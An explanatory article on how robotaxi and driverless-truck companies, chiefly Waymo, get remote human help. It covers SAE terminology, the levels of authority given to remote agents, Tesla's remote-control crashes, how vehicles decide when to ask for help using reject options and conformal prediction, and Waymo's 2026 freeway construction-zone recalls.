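# Fleet response: how autonomous vehicles ask people for help, and whether that counts as human control

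## What fleet response is

Fleet response is how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives its driverless cars human help from a distance. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a person in an operations centre, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and replies. The car drives itself throughout, and its software may follow or reject the reply. Most US companies that run robotaxis or driverless trucks use some version of this design, which the industry generally calls remote assistance. Job titles for the people who answer vary by company, but "remote agent" covers them all.

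### One request from start to finish

Waymo's May 2024 blog post *Fleet response* describes the arrangement, with a construction site as its main example. A car approaches roadworks where the crew has placed cones in an unusual pattern. The cones clearly shift or close a lane, but it is hard to tell which. The Waymo Driver, the company's name for the hardware and software that drive the car, sends a request to a remote agent to confirm which lane the crew meant to close.

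The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question, according to a February 2026 letter from Waymo to US Senator Edward Markey. Until the request arrives, the agent is not watching any car. Before answering, the agent sees live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car's sensors have detected around it, and can rewind the feeds to see how the scene developed.

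The exchange takes seconds on average, including transmission and the time the agent needs to look and respond. Network delay is a small part of this. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Meanwhile, the software keeps driving and reassessing the scene, and it may no longer need help because traffic has moved or the car has a better view. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

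If an answer arrives, the software treats it as one more input and checks it against what the sensors currently show. The car then drives on, or stops if that is safer. A stopped car can often set off again by itself. When it cannot, Waymo's roadside staff retrieve it. Meanwhile, the agent has returned to a general pool to wait for a request from another car.

Besides naming the closed lane, an agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it to consider. Waymo's example is a blocked, narrow street where a car has to make way for a truck. The software does not normally cross private driveways, and the agent's guidance helps it find the extra room. All of these forms of help can be called "hints", since the software may use or discard them.

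Waymo's cars still have trouble with construction zones. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered active work zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). In June Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. An agent can resolve only the doubts that the software registers, so a car whose software mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request help.

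### The standard terms

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary from J3016, the standard that defines the six levels of driving automation. SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the vehicle industry, publishes it as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The 2021 revision added terms for remote support, as SAE International announced in *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

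The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, including steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the road and reacting to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes strategic choices such as where to go and when to set off. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the Waymo Driver, is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis.

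At Level 4, which SAE International calls "high driving automation", the ADS performs the whole driving task within a limited set of conditions, such as certain streets or kinds of weather. It also handles the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the vehicle is about to leave those conditions. The fallback may end in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle might stop in its lane or move to the shoulder. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the system prompts them.

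Level 4 therefore carries no expectation that anyone will need to intervene, though the vehicle may still ask for help. The standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, in response to an event, to "facilitate trip continuation" when the ADS meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle is supposed to stay safe without that help. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that its safety requirements cover the case where nobody answers, in which the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway.

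How reassuring this is depends on how safe the stop is. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that a vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition and still pose an unacceptable risk. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The manoeuvre was unsafe under their assumptions.

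The standard gives two examples of remote assistance. In one, a vehicle reaches unannounced roadworks and reports that it cannot proceed, and a person provides a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. A person looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. Waymo's practice is wider than the definition in one respect. Waymo writes in its letter that its ADS may send a request "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", so a request does not necessarily mean the car is stuck.

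In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time, by steering, braking, accelerating or changing gear. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes this from remote assistance by who carries out the driving act, which is the remote driver in remote driving and the driving system in remote assistance. The remote assistant may still take part in the planning. The workplace follows from the task, so its equipment does not determine which activity is being performed.

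Waymo says it has never used remote driving. The closest it comes is a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent could prompt the car to move forward at 2 miles per hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Who has the last word

In fleet response, a person advises the vehicle, but the ADS has final authority, meaning that it decides what the vehicle does when the advice differs from its own assessment. This reverses the arrangement people usually encounter under the phrase "human in the loop", where a program makes a suggestion and a person decides. For example, a program marks a shadow on a scan and a radiologist decides whether it matters, or a bank's software flags a payment and an employee blocks it or lets it through.

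One of Waymo's videos shows this. An agent suggests a route, but the ADS waits because it detects a cyclist who will soon be in the way. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space. The agent then proposes that the car merge back into the road, and it does.

The ADS can refuse the agent's answer because the agent sees a slightly old picture and replies some seconds after the question, while the ADS has the current view. A car that always obeyed might act on an answer that no longer fit the scene. The power to refuse also offers some protection against a careless agent or an intruder on the network, and both Waymo and Aurora cite it when they describe their cybersecurity.

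J3016 does not require any of this. Its entry on remote driving states that the remote driver "has the authority to overrule the ADS", but its entry on remote assistance does not specify whether the remote assistant has that authority. It requires only that the ADS perform the driving. A car that did its own steering and braking but followed every instruction could still fit the definition.

In November 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an SAE-affiliated group, published a best practice that describes remote assistance as guidance, suggestions or recommendations "without direct control of the vehicle" (AVSC 2023). Aurora, which led the push for these definitions, says the ADS alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Companies now go further and say the ADS also determines whether to carry it out. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told the senator that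 its ADS must validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Companies differ, however, in what they let an agent suggest.

An ADS can refuse bad advice only if it can recognise that the advice is bad. If it detects a cyclist, it can refuse a suggested path that would cross the cyclist's. It is less able to judge the answer when it has asked which lane is closed, because it asked about something it could not tell for itself. It can check that the suggested lane is physically clear, but a clear lane may still be closed. Senator Markey's office (2026) reported that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice, and that an investigation of a Waymo incident by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, casts doubt on the claim.

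### Where the idea came from

Fleet response descends from supervisory control, a concept that the engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop. An early text, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms from a distance. In Sheridan's definition, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, a person programs a computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. By the time of *Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983), such jobs existed in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and deep-ocean robotics.

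In fleet response, as in supervisory control, a human steps in intermittently while a computer runs its own control loop. However, the human agents do not follow a car along its route, so they do not receive a steady flow of information, and they do not have a supervisor's authority over the computer.

Roboticists made that second change in the 1990s. In *Collaborative Control* (1999), Fong, Thorpe and Baur proposed that a robot should send requests to a person instead of the person always being "in charge". The robot would treat the human as an imprecise and limited source of information, like a noisy sensor. They tested this in an office by putting a cardboard cat in the robot's path. When its sonar detected an obstacle, the robot stopped, sent its operator a camera image and asked, "Can I drive through?" The operator said yes, and the robot went on. The SAE standard's example of an empty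 bag, which came some twenty years later, is nearly the same.

Fong, Thorpe and Baur's account of that experiment, in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, already contains much of the modern design. The robot has to detect its own limits. It also has to keep itself safe, because the human may be away or wrong, and it may need to weigh an answer rather than take it at face value. The researchers also rated their users for accuracy. The question about driving through required a score of 50 out of 100, and they rated novices at 30. Waymo's certificates for particular types of request serve a similar purpose.

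In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) had eight volunteers drive a robot around a cluttered laboratory and respond to its questions. At one point the robot stopped for a simulated rise in temperature and asked for a new safety limit. Two volunteers set the limit as high as they could so that it would not ask again, which is a fair reason not to trust every answer. Another volunteer's remark captures what is unfamiliar about the role: "The robot seems to decide how to use me." A study of eight people in one laboratory cannot show how trained agents behave.

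Waymo's 2024 post compared fleet response to "phone-a-friend". The company's tone was firmer in 2026, after Senator Markey opened an investigation into remote assistance at seven companies on 3 February and raised the subject at a Senate hearing the next day. Waymo replied with its letter and a public statement, *Advice, not control* (2026). The statement said that agents answer specific requests and do not continuously monitor vehicles, and that the system can "use or reject" what they send. It also rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Aurora, by contrast, compares its own specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. With the whole fleet on the road, that would be one agent for every 43 cars, far too few to watch each car closely.

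### Two questions about the design

Anyone who builds a fleet response system has to decide how much an agent may propose, what should trigger a request, how the ADS can check an answer to a question it could not resolve itself, and what the car should do in traffic while it waits. A poor choice on any of these can leave a car blocking a street or send it the wrong way on a person's advice.

The other question is whether people are still in control. Waymo's slogan, "Advice, not control", addresses the fear that somebody in a distant office is steering the car. Taken literally, it also means that the one person looking at the scene on the company's behalf does not control what happens there. People still decide where the car goes and when it sets off, which SAE does not count as part of the driving task, and people wrote the software that accepts or rejects the advice. Whether that is enough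 depends on what human control requires, and on who is responsible for the outcome when the car takes bad advice or rejects good advice.

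## Choosing how much authority the remote person gets

A remote agent can answer a factual question, approve the vehicle's plan, propose a path, issue a one-off command, or take over the steering and brakes. The person's authority generally rises in that order, but it also depends on how much of the input the ADS can still reject. For example, someone steering a car whose automatic emergency braking still works may be less able to cause a collision than someone who tells the car that the obstacle ahead is only a shadow.

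In letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026, seven companies described how much authority they give remote staff. Aurora gives the least, limiting its agents to information and advice (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*), while Tesla gives the most, allowing its operators to drive the car.

Driving software senses the surroundings, plans what to do, and acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts six forms of remote help by the stages at which a person supports or replaces the software.

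### Answering a factual question

The agent sends a fact about the scene, such as that an object is an empty bag or that the road crew has closed the left lane. The ADS then does all the planning and driving. Majstorović and colleagues describe a version for objects that the car has detected wrongly or cannot identify. The car sends the agent its list of detected objects and a map of free space, shown in 3D with the camera video overlaid. The agent draws a polygon around the doubtful object, and the ADS reclassifies that area as clear or blocked.

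This method demands little of the agent, who does not have to plan a route or control a moving car. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024), which reviews earlier experiments, found only one that compared the method with direct remote control. Operators in that experiment had a lower mental load with this method.

The ADS can still avoid anything it classifies as an obstacle, but the agent's answer can change that classification. If the agent wrongly marks an area as clear, the ADS may ignore an object it had detected correctly. For this reason, *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* calls for the person to keep watching whenever an answer takes the car outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which the ADS is designed to work. Waymo's agents return to the general pool once the car proceeds, which is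 safe only if the ADS can handle whatever comes next by itself.

### Approving the vehicle's plan

With this option, the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and the agent authorises it. In *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) report that operators at Argo AI, a self-driving company, could only authorise actions that the ADS had recommended. At Motional, a robotaxi company, the car stops and sends a plan to the agent, who can approve it or suggest another.

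Since the plan comes from the ADS, the agent cannot send the car instructions it is unable to carry out. The ADS can also drop an approved plan if something moves into the path. The drawback is that this approach depends on the software's ability to find a plan, and sometimes it will find none, or none that its own limits allow.

Majstorović and Diermeyer (2023), in *Dynamic Collaborative Path Planning for Remote Assistance of Highly-Automated Vehicles*, propose a way to deal with those limits. When the car cannot continue within them, it widens its search to bus driveways, parking areas, pavements and unpaved ground, and it considers crossing a solid line. It gives each stretch of a possible route a cost:

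c = w₁d + w₂/p

Here d is the distance and p is a preference value, which is higher for more acceptable places to drive. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between the two. A pavement has a lower p than a bus driveway, so the car will favour it only if the alternative is much longer or does not exist. The operator usually gets up to three candidate paths, each labelled with the limits it would break. More choices might overwhelm the operator.

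In this design, the car remains responsible for driving and safety, and it can stop at any point. The operator is responsible for the legality of the exception. This power is narrow, but the car will not drive on a pavement until a person permits it.

May Mobility's agents appear to have a similar power. According to the company's letter, they can suggest driving choices, or approve choices by the vehicle that may take it outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The company gives no examples. The ADS still has to validate each choice, but the wording implies that an approval can permit something the vehicle would not otherwise do.

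Lifting a limit becomes dangerous if the connection then fails. Brettin and colleagues consider a car that an operator guides through roadworks outside the ADS's design domain. If the link degrades halfway through, the operator can no longer help, and the ADS may be unable to stop safely in conditions it wasn't designed for. This can happen whether the operator is advising or driving.

### Proposing a path

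The agent can also draw the route, typically by clicking a series of points on a camera image or map, which software joins into a path. The ADS uses the path as a reference and plans its own speed and exact course, so it may deviate from the points or not proceed. In one variant, the agent marks out a corridor instead, which leaves the ADS more freedom to choose its path.

Waymo, Zoox and Motional let agents suggest paths. Motional gives the example of a crowded pick-up area, where an agent might request two lane changes in a row to get around a blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

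This helps when the ADS cannot find a good plan by itself, and it tolerates delay because the car steers and brakes itself. However, the agent can intervene only in steps, which Majstorović and colleagues warn may make the car repeatedly stop and start.

Trajectory guidance, a closely related design, gives the person much more authority. The operator may still be clicking on a camera image, but now sets the speed as well as the path, and the car has no planning stage that could adapt or reject the route. Majstorović and colleagues therefore classify it as remote driving.

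In one early version of trajectory guidance, the operator sent segments a few metres long, and the car stopped at the end of each unless another had arrived. This made its response to a lost connection predictable, but the operator had to keep sending segments, which *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) identifies as a significant drawback. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* found only one comparison with direct control, in which trajectory guidance coped better with delay and slippery roads but was slower.

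### Issuing a command

Tesla's operators can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed, reboot its systems, change its destination or a waypoint, and lock or unlock its doors. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* reports that some researchers class actions like these as "remote intervention", in which a person overrides the ADS but does not go on to drive. The category also includes releasing a car to start its trip, ordering a safe stop, switching off the ADS and sounding the horn.

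How much the ADS can refuse depends on the command. A new destination leaves all the driving to the ADS. The ADS could check for obstacles before a nudge, but it has little basis for judging whether it needs a reboot. According to Tesla's letter, the system checks the connection and the vehicle's health before it accepts any command, and it may withhold some functions depending on the car's situation.

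Commands can free a stuck car in moments, without sending roadside staff. The risk is that the remote person, relying on a camera view, orders a movement that the ADS has not chosen.

Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph belongs near this level. As of February 2026, it had not been used outside training. There is a strong argument for having it, because a car stopped in a fast lane is in more danger than one creeping out of it. The steering angles are fixed, so the agent does not continuously steer, but the agent would be starting a specific physical movement, which is more than giving advice. Waymo does not specify in its letter whether the ADS could refuse this prompt.

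### Driving remotely

In direct control, the operator watches the car's sensor feeds and sends back steering angles and pedal positions. This requires almost nothing of the ADS, so it can rescue a car whose perception or planning has failed. But it also removes the checks that protect against a bad decision by the operator, unless the designer puts some back.

Shared control is one way to limit the remote operator's authority. The operator uses a steering wheel and pedals, but a controller on the car overrides any input that would lead to a collision or take the car off the road. In one system that Majstorović and colleagues describe, which was tested in a real vehicle, the software gains more authority as the predicted risk rises. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) gives automatic emergency braking as another example of a system that can override a remote driver. Shared control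 needs working perception, so it is less useful when perception has failed.

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies to tell Senator Markey that its operators may drive. It describes direct control as a last resort. Operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and only if the ADS grants access. The system then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla's letter also states that direct input begins only when the vehicle is stationary.

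Electrek (2026) had identified three crashes under remote control by July 2026. Its count had risen to five by October, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*:

- In July 2025, a car in Austin would not move forward. An operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, an operator in Austin drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
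- In May 2026, a car in Houston hit a tree stump.
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a parked SUV at about 0.4 mph while moving between it and a concrete mixer.
- Also in August, a car in an Austin alley hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the cars were carrying no passengers in the two earliest crashes or in the two in August. Tesla does not disclose how often operators take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for those takeovers.

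A speed cap reduces the force of a collision but does not always prevent one. At least four of the five crashes happened below 10 mph. All five cars hit stationary objects, so whatever collision protection was active did not prevent contact. Delay probably does not fully explain the crashes, since a car travelling at 0.4 mph moves only about 9 centimetres in half a second. Tight gaps may also be hard to judge through cameras. Majstorović and colleagues list reduced awareness of the surroundings, along with delay, as a main difficulty of direct control.

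### Why delay matters more for driving

A remote driver steers by watching where the car is and continuously correcting its course. If the video or steering commands are delayed, each correction is for a position the car has already left. In remote assistance, the car makes these corrections itself, so a slow connection delays the agent's answer but not the car's braking.

The median one-way delay at Waymo's centres abroad is 250 milliseconds, so a round trip takes half a second if the delay is the same in both directions. A car at 30 mph would travel about 6.7 metres between filming a scene and receiving a remote driver's response. At the US median of 150 milliseconds each way, it would travel about 4 metres. Both distances assume that the driver reacts instantly, so the real ones would be longer.

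Delay matters less at low speeds. With the same half-second round trip, a car travels about 2.2 metres at 10 mph and 45 centimetres at 2 mph. This is a good reason for limits like Tesla's, although Tesla's letter doesn't include the delay figures needed to calculate the distances for its own cars.

Senator Markey had asked for worst-case delays as well as averages. Waymo gave median delays. May Mobility reported that the delay from its vehicles to its Michigan centre is generally 100 to 140 milliseconds, and Nuro, which develops driving software for carmakers and ride services, put its total delay at "just a few hundred milliseconds". None of these figures measures the rare long delays, which are the most likely to make remote driving fail. Designers have tried to compensate for delay with displays that predict where the car and the moving objects around it will be when a command arrives.

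Waymo's two US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay, because delay depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance.

Advice can also go out of date, some kinds faster than others. An empty bag will probably still be an empty bag in five seconds, but a gap in traffic may have closed. An ADS that accepts paths must therefore recheck more than one that accepts only facts. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is around them, even if the agent was looking at an outdated image.

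### Where the seven companies stand

The table runs roughly from less human authority to more, based on the companies' letters.

| Company | What the agent may send | What the ADS may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information or advice, for example at an unusual road closure | Act on it only if and when it finds a safe way |
| Nuro | Limited, structured input in unclear situations | Override input that could create a safety risk |
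| Zoox | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | Decide whether and how to follow it |
| May Mobility | Suggestions, and approval of choices outside pre-approved behaviour | Reject, adjust or delay them |
| Motional | Approval of a plan, another path, or a direction to move or stop | Decline to proceed if it detects a safety risk |
| Waymo | Answers and suggested paths, plus the 2 mph prompt | Use or reject advice; no specific statement about the prompt |
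| Tesla | Advice, changes of path, discrete commands and, as a last resort, direct control | Grant or withhold direct control, and limit its speed |

It is unclear how much authority Aurora and Nuro give their remote agents because neither company lists the kinds of input that agents can send. Aurora's "advice" could be broad, since Bogdoll and colleagues reported in 2021 that the company's specialists could support the ADS in mapping, perception, route planning and trajectory planning.

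The descriptions also come from the companies themselves. Waymo reports that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its programme in 2025 and examined whether its agents were providing remote assistance or driving remotely. TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo followed industry best practice for remote assistance.

### How researchers divide the options

Most researchers distinguish driving a car remotely from advising it, but they don't all use the same test. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* classifies the person's role by where the vehicle uses their input. The person is assisting if the software uses the input only for sensing or planning, and driving if the input goes directly to the controllers, steering or brakes.

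Suppose a car cannot tell whether a dark patch ahead is an object or a shadow. If an operator turned a steering wheel to go around it, and the software read this as the answer "object" without turning the car's own wheels, that would be assistance. By the same reasoning, a mouse click that went straight to the throttle would be driving. Whether Waymo's 2 mph tool counts as assistance or driving would depend on whether the agent's prompt passes through the planning software, which the company has not specified in its letter.

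Bogdoll and colleagues rank the options by how capable the ADS has to be, which gives a different order from ranking them by human authority. At Level 0 the remote person only monitors. At Level 1 the person drives, and at Level 2 the car helps them avoid collisions while they drive. At Level 3 the person helps the car interpret its surroundings, at Level 4 they suggest goals or waypoints, and at Level 5 they authorise options the car has worked out.

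Answering a factual question is therefore the form of assistance closest to driving on their scale, even though it may look like the smallest intervention. A car that needs a person to identify an object can't fully perceive its surroundings, whereas a car that offers a choice of workable plans has done nearly all the work itself. A designer can use both rankings, one to judge how much the person can make the car do and the other to judge how much the car can do without the person.

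Bogdoll and colleagues also found a gap in SAE's definition of remote assistance. SAE treats recognising objects as part of the driving task, which the ADS has to perform itself. On a strict reading, an agent who tells the car what an object is would not be giving remote assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues classify that help as assistance anyway, and the sensing-and-planning test gives the same result.

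There is less agreement on the terms than on the concepts. A paper submitted to a United Nations road-safety forum uses "remote management" to cover driving, monitoring and assistance. Bogdoll and colleagues use it for work such as dispatching cars and talking to passengers, while a group of human-factors specialists uses it for indirect help to the automated driving system.

Company job titles are also an unreliable guide to how much authority the remote person has. Tesla uses "remote assistance operator" for a person who may drive a car at up to 10 mph. Motional says in its letter that it does not use remote assistance operators, yet its agents approve plans and suggest paths much as other companies' agents do.

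## Deciding when the vehicle should ask for help

A remote agent can help only after the vehicle has sent a request. The condition that makes the ADS send one is called a trigger. More requests let people prevent more of the car's mistakes, but too many tie up staff and may hold up traffic. Researchers worked out a rule for balancing these effects decades ago, but it needs an accurate estimate of how likely the car is to be wrong. Waymo's record in freeway construction zones suggests that this estimate is the part most likely to fail.

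### What triggers a request

Waymo's example of oddly placed cones illustrates low confidence in a perception. The sensors may detect every cone, but the software cannot determine which lane they close.

In other cases the software understands the scene but has no acceptable plan, perhaps because the only way past a parked lorry crosses a solid line. The mix of requests can change quickly. In a letter to Senator Markey, Motional said that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% by March 2026. It credits the drop to better lane changes and avoidance. These are shares of the total, so we can't tell from them whether its cars ask for help less often overall.

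A rule can also require a person's confirmation no matter how confident the software is. May Mobility seems to use this kind of rule, since its vehicles get approval for choices outside pre-approved behaviour. An assessor can easily inspect such a rule by reading the list of manoeuvres that need approval.

A detected collision also triggers a request for help. Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach an operator in about 100 milliseconds, so that a person can confirm what happened. The car is supposed to pull over even without that confirmation. A specialised team then deals with the police, the rider and the tow truck.

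Finally, a rider can ask for help. Tesla's remote staff respond to requests from the ADS or from a rider, and they can talk to the rider over two-way audio. A rider may notice a mistake the software has missed, but this doesn't help when the car is empty or the rider is asleep.

Like Waymo's agents, Tesla's operators wait for requests. They watch a queue and cannot connect to cars at will. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet, but the company says they are not "in the loop" until the ADS contacts them.

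### Weighing the cost of asking

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should decline to classify one and set it aside for other treatment, such as inspection by a person. Chow showed that the best policy is to decline whenever the probability of error passes a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors and refusals are. Statisticians call this classification with a reject option.

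The person who gets the difficult cases also makes mistakes, and there is little point in handing over a case that the person finds just as hard. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed "learning to defer", in which a system takes the human decision-maker's accuracy into account when it learns which cases to pass on.

For a car, the resulting rule is to ask when

p × L > c + h × L

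Here p is the probability of an error if the car acts alone, h is the probability of an error with help, L is the cost of an error and c is the cost of asking. Dividing by L gives a threshold for p:

p > h + c/L

Suppose, for illustration, that an error causes a loss of 1,000 units, asking for help causes a loss of 2, and the error rate with help is 0.5%. Asking then loses 2 + 5 = 7 units on average, so the car should ask when its own error rate exceeds 0.7%. At an error rate of 2%, acting alone would lose 20 units on average, 13 more than asking. At 0.6%, acting alone would lose 6, so the car should carry on without asking.

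The threshold should change with the situation. If waiting for an answer means stopping in a live traffic lane, the penalty for asking might be 30 units instead of 2, and the threshold would rise to 3.5%. If the worst likely outcome is a scraped bumper in a car park, the penalty for an error might be only 100 units. With the penalty for asking still at 2 units, the threshold would then be 2.5%.

Asking causes little disruption if the car can keep driving while it waits. This helps explain why Waymo's cars may send a request even when they could confidently proceed. The request takes a little of an agent's time, and the software usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the threshold in the example falls to 0.52%.

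The ADS's ability to reject advice can lower the threshold further, because h is then the error rate of the person and the software together, which may be lower than the person's alone. How much lower depends on how well the software detects wrong answers.

### When the car's estimate is wrong

The car has only its software's estimate of p, not the true value. Suppose the software estimates an error rate of 0.3% for a scene where the true rate is 5%. According to the rule, acting alone costs 3 units and asking costs 7, so the car drives on. The true expected cost of driving on is 50 units, 43 more than asking.

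Even if asking cost nothing, the threshold would still be 0.5%, above the 0.3% that the software reports. The car would therefore never ask about scenes of this kind, however many agents were free.

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, it should be wrong in about 5% of the scenes where it reports a 5% chance of error. Engineers check this by grouping predictions with similar stated probabilities of error and comparing those probabilities with each group's actual error rate.

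Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident. A simple correction worked well on their test data. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using examples not used in training, before converting them into probabilities. However, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that calibration got worse as test data moved away from the training data. This is a problem for a car because it most needs help in unfamiliar scenes.

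Software can also be well calibrated on average but miss a dangerous exception. For example, it might report a 0.3% error rate for every scene when the true rate is 5% in freeway lane closures, which make up 1% of scenes, and about 0.25% in the rest. The overall error rate is 0.3%, so the software is perfectly calibrated, yet it never asks for help with the closures.

To find the exception, engineers have to test closures separately. If a car handles n independent closures without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.7% would take about 430 closures in a row without an error. Any change to the software could require new tests.

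### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction can set the trigger without assuming that the software's stated probabilities are accurate. Engineers start with n scenes for which they know the right answer. They score each scene by taking the probability that the software assigned to the right answer and subtracting it from 1, so the score is high when that probability is low.

They then choose a tolerable miss rate, ε, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, is the cut-off, q. In a new scene, the software keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q. If only one answer remains, the machine acts on it; otherwise, it asks for help.

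With 99 scenes and a miss rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the software keeps any answer with a probability of at least 30%. If it gives "left lane closed" 55% and "right lane closed" 40%, both answers remain and the car sends a request. If it gives "left lane closed" 92%, only that answer remains and the car proceeds.

The method guarantees that the kept answers include the right one at least 90% of the time, provided new scenes come from the same mix as the test scenes. This holds even if the original probabilities are badly calibrated, but poor probabilities generally produce longer lists of answers and therefore more requests for help.

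*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied conformal prediction to robots. Its system, KnowNo, used a large language model to plan tasks. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The language model writes several possible next steps as a multiple-choice question, including "none of these", and assigns each a probability. If conformal prediction leaves more than one option, the robot asks the person to choose. The user can set a target success rate, but the guarantee of meeting it depends on the person answering correctly.

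KnowNo relies on a fixed set of test scenes, which goes out of date when conditions change. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* by having a robot keep updating its measure of uncertainty from human feedback while it worked. Their method allows for feedback that arrives only now and then. In tests on a robot arm with seven joints, the robot's measured uncertainty rose when the human expert changed how they wanted a task done, and it asked for more help than robots using earlier methods.

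*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate failure detector to a model that controls a robot. The detector reads the model's internal activity and produces a single number for how likely the task is to fail. The researchers trained it on successful and failed attempts, then tested it on tasks it had not seen, in simulation and on real robots. They used conformal prediction to set the level at which it would raise an alarm, so that the robot could stop, go back or ask for help. This has an advantage over using the planner's own confidence estimate, because the detector has learned from cases in which the planner failed.

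None of these methods solves the problem of rare exceptions. Conformal prediction's basic guarantee limits only the average miss rate across all scenes, so the permitted misses could all occur at freeway closures. Lower miss rates also require more data. At a 0.7% miss rate, the method cannot rule out any answer until it has at least 142 test scenes, and a separate guarantee for closures would require at least 142 closures.

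### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, on 17 June, lists thirteen cases of its cars entering construction zones. The first was on 11 April, five months after the opening, when a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane.

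Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. According to the filing, the software failed to recognise construction zones and/or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

If the software does not recognise a closure, its estimate of p is wrong, as in the example of the car that reports 0.3%. If it recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else, it has misjudged how bad entering the closure is compared with the alternative. Better calibration would help with the first problem but not the second. Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise the closures, but does not say how many of the Bay Area entries had each cause.

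A passenger's account fits either explanation. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police ahead, "and it sped up". The police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential area.

According to NHTSA's amended report of 2 July, Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority than other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one.

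It did not solve the problem. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

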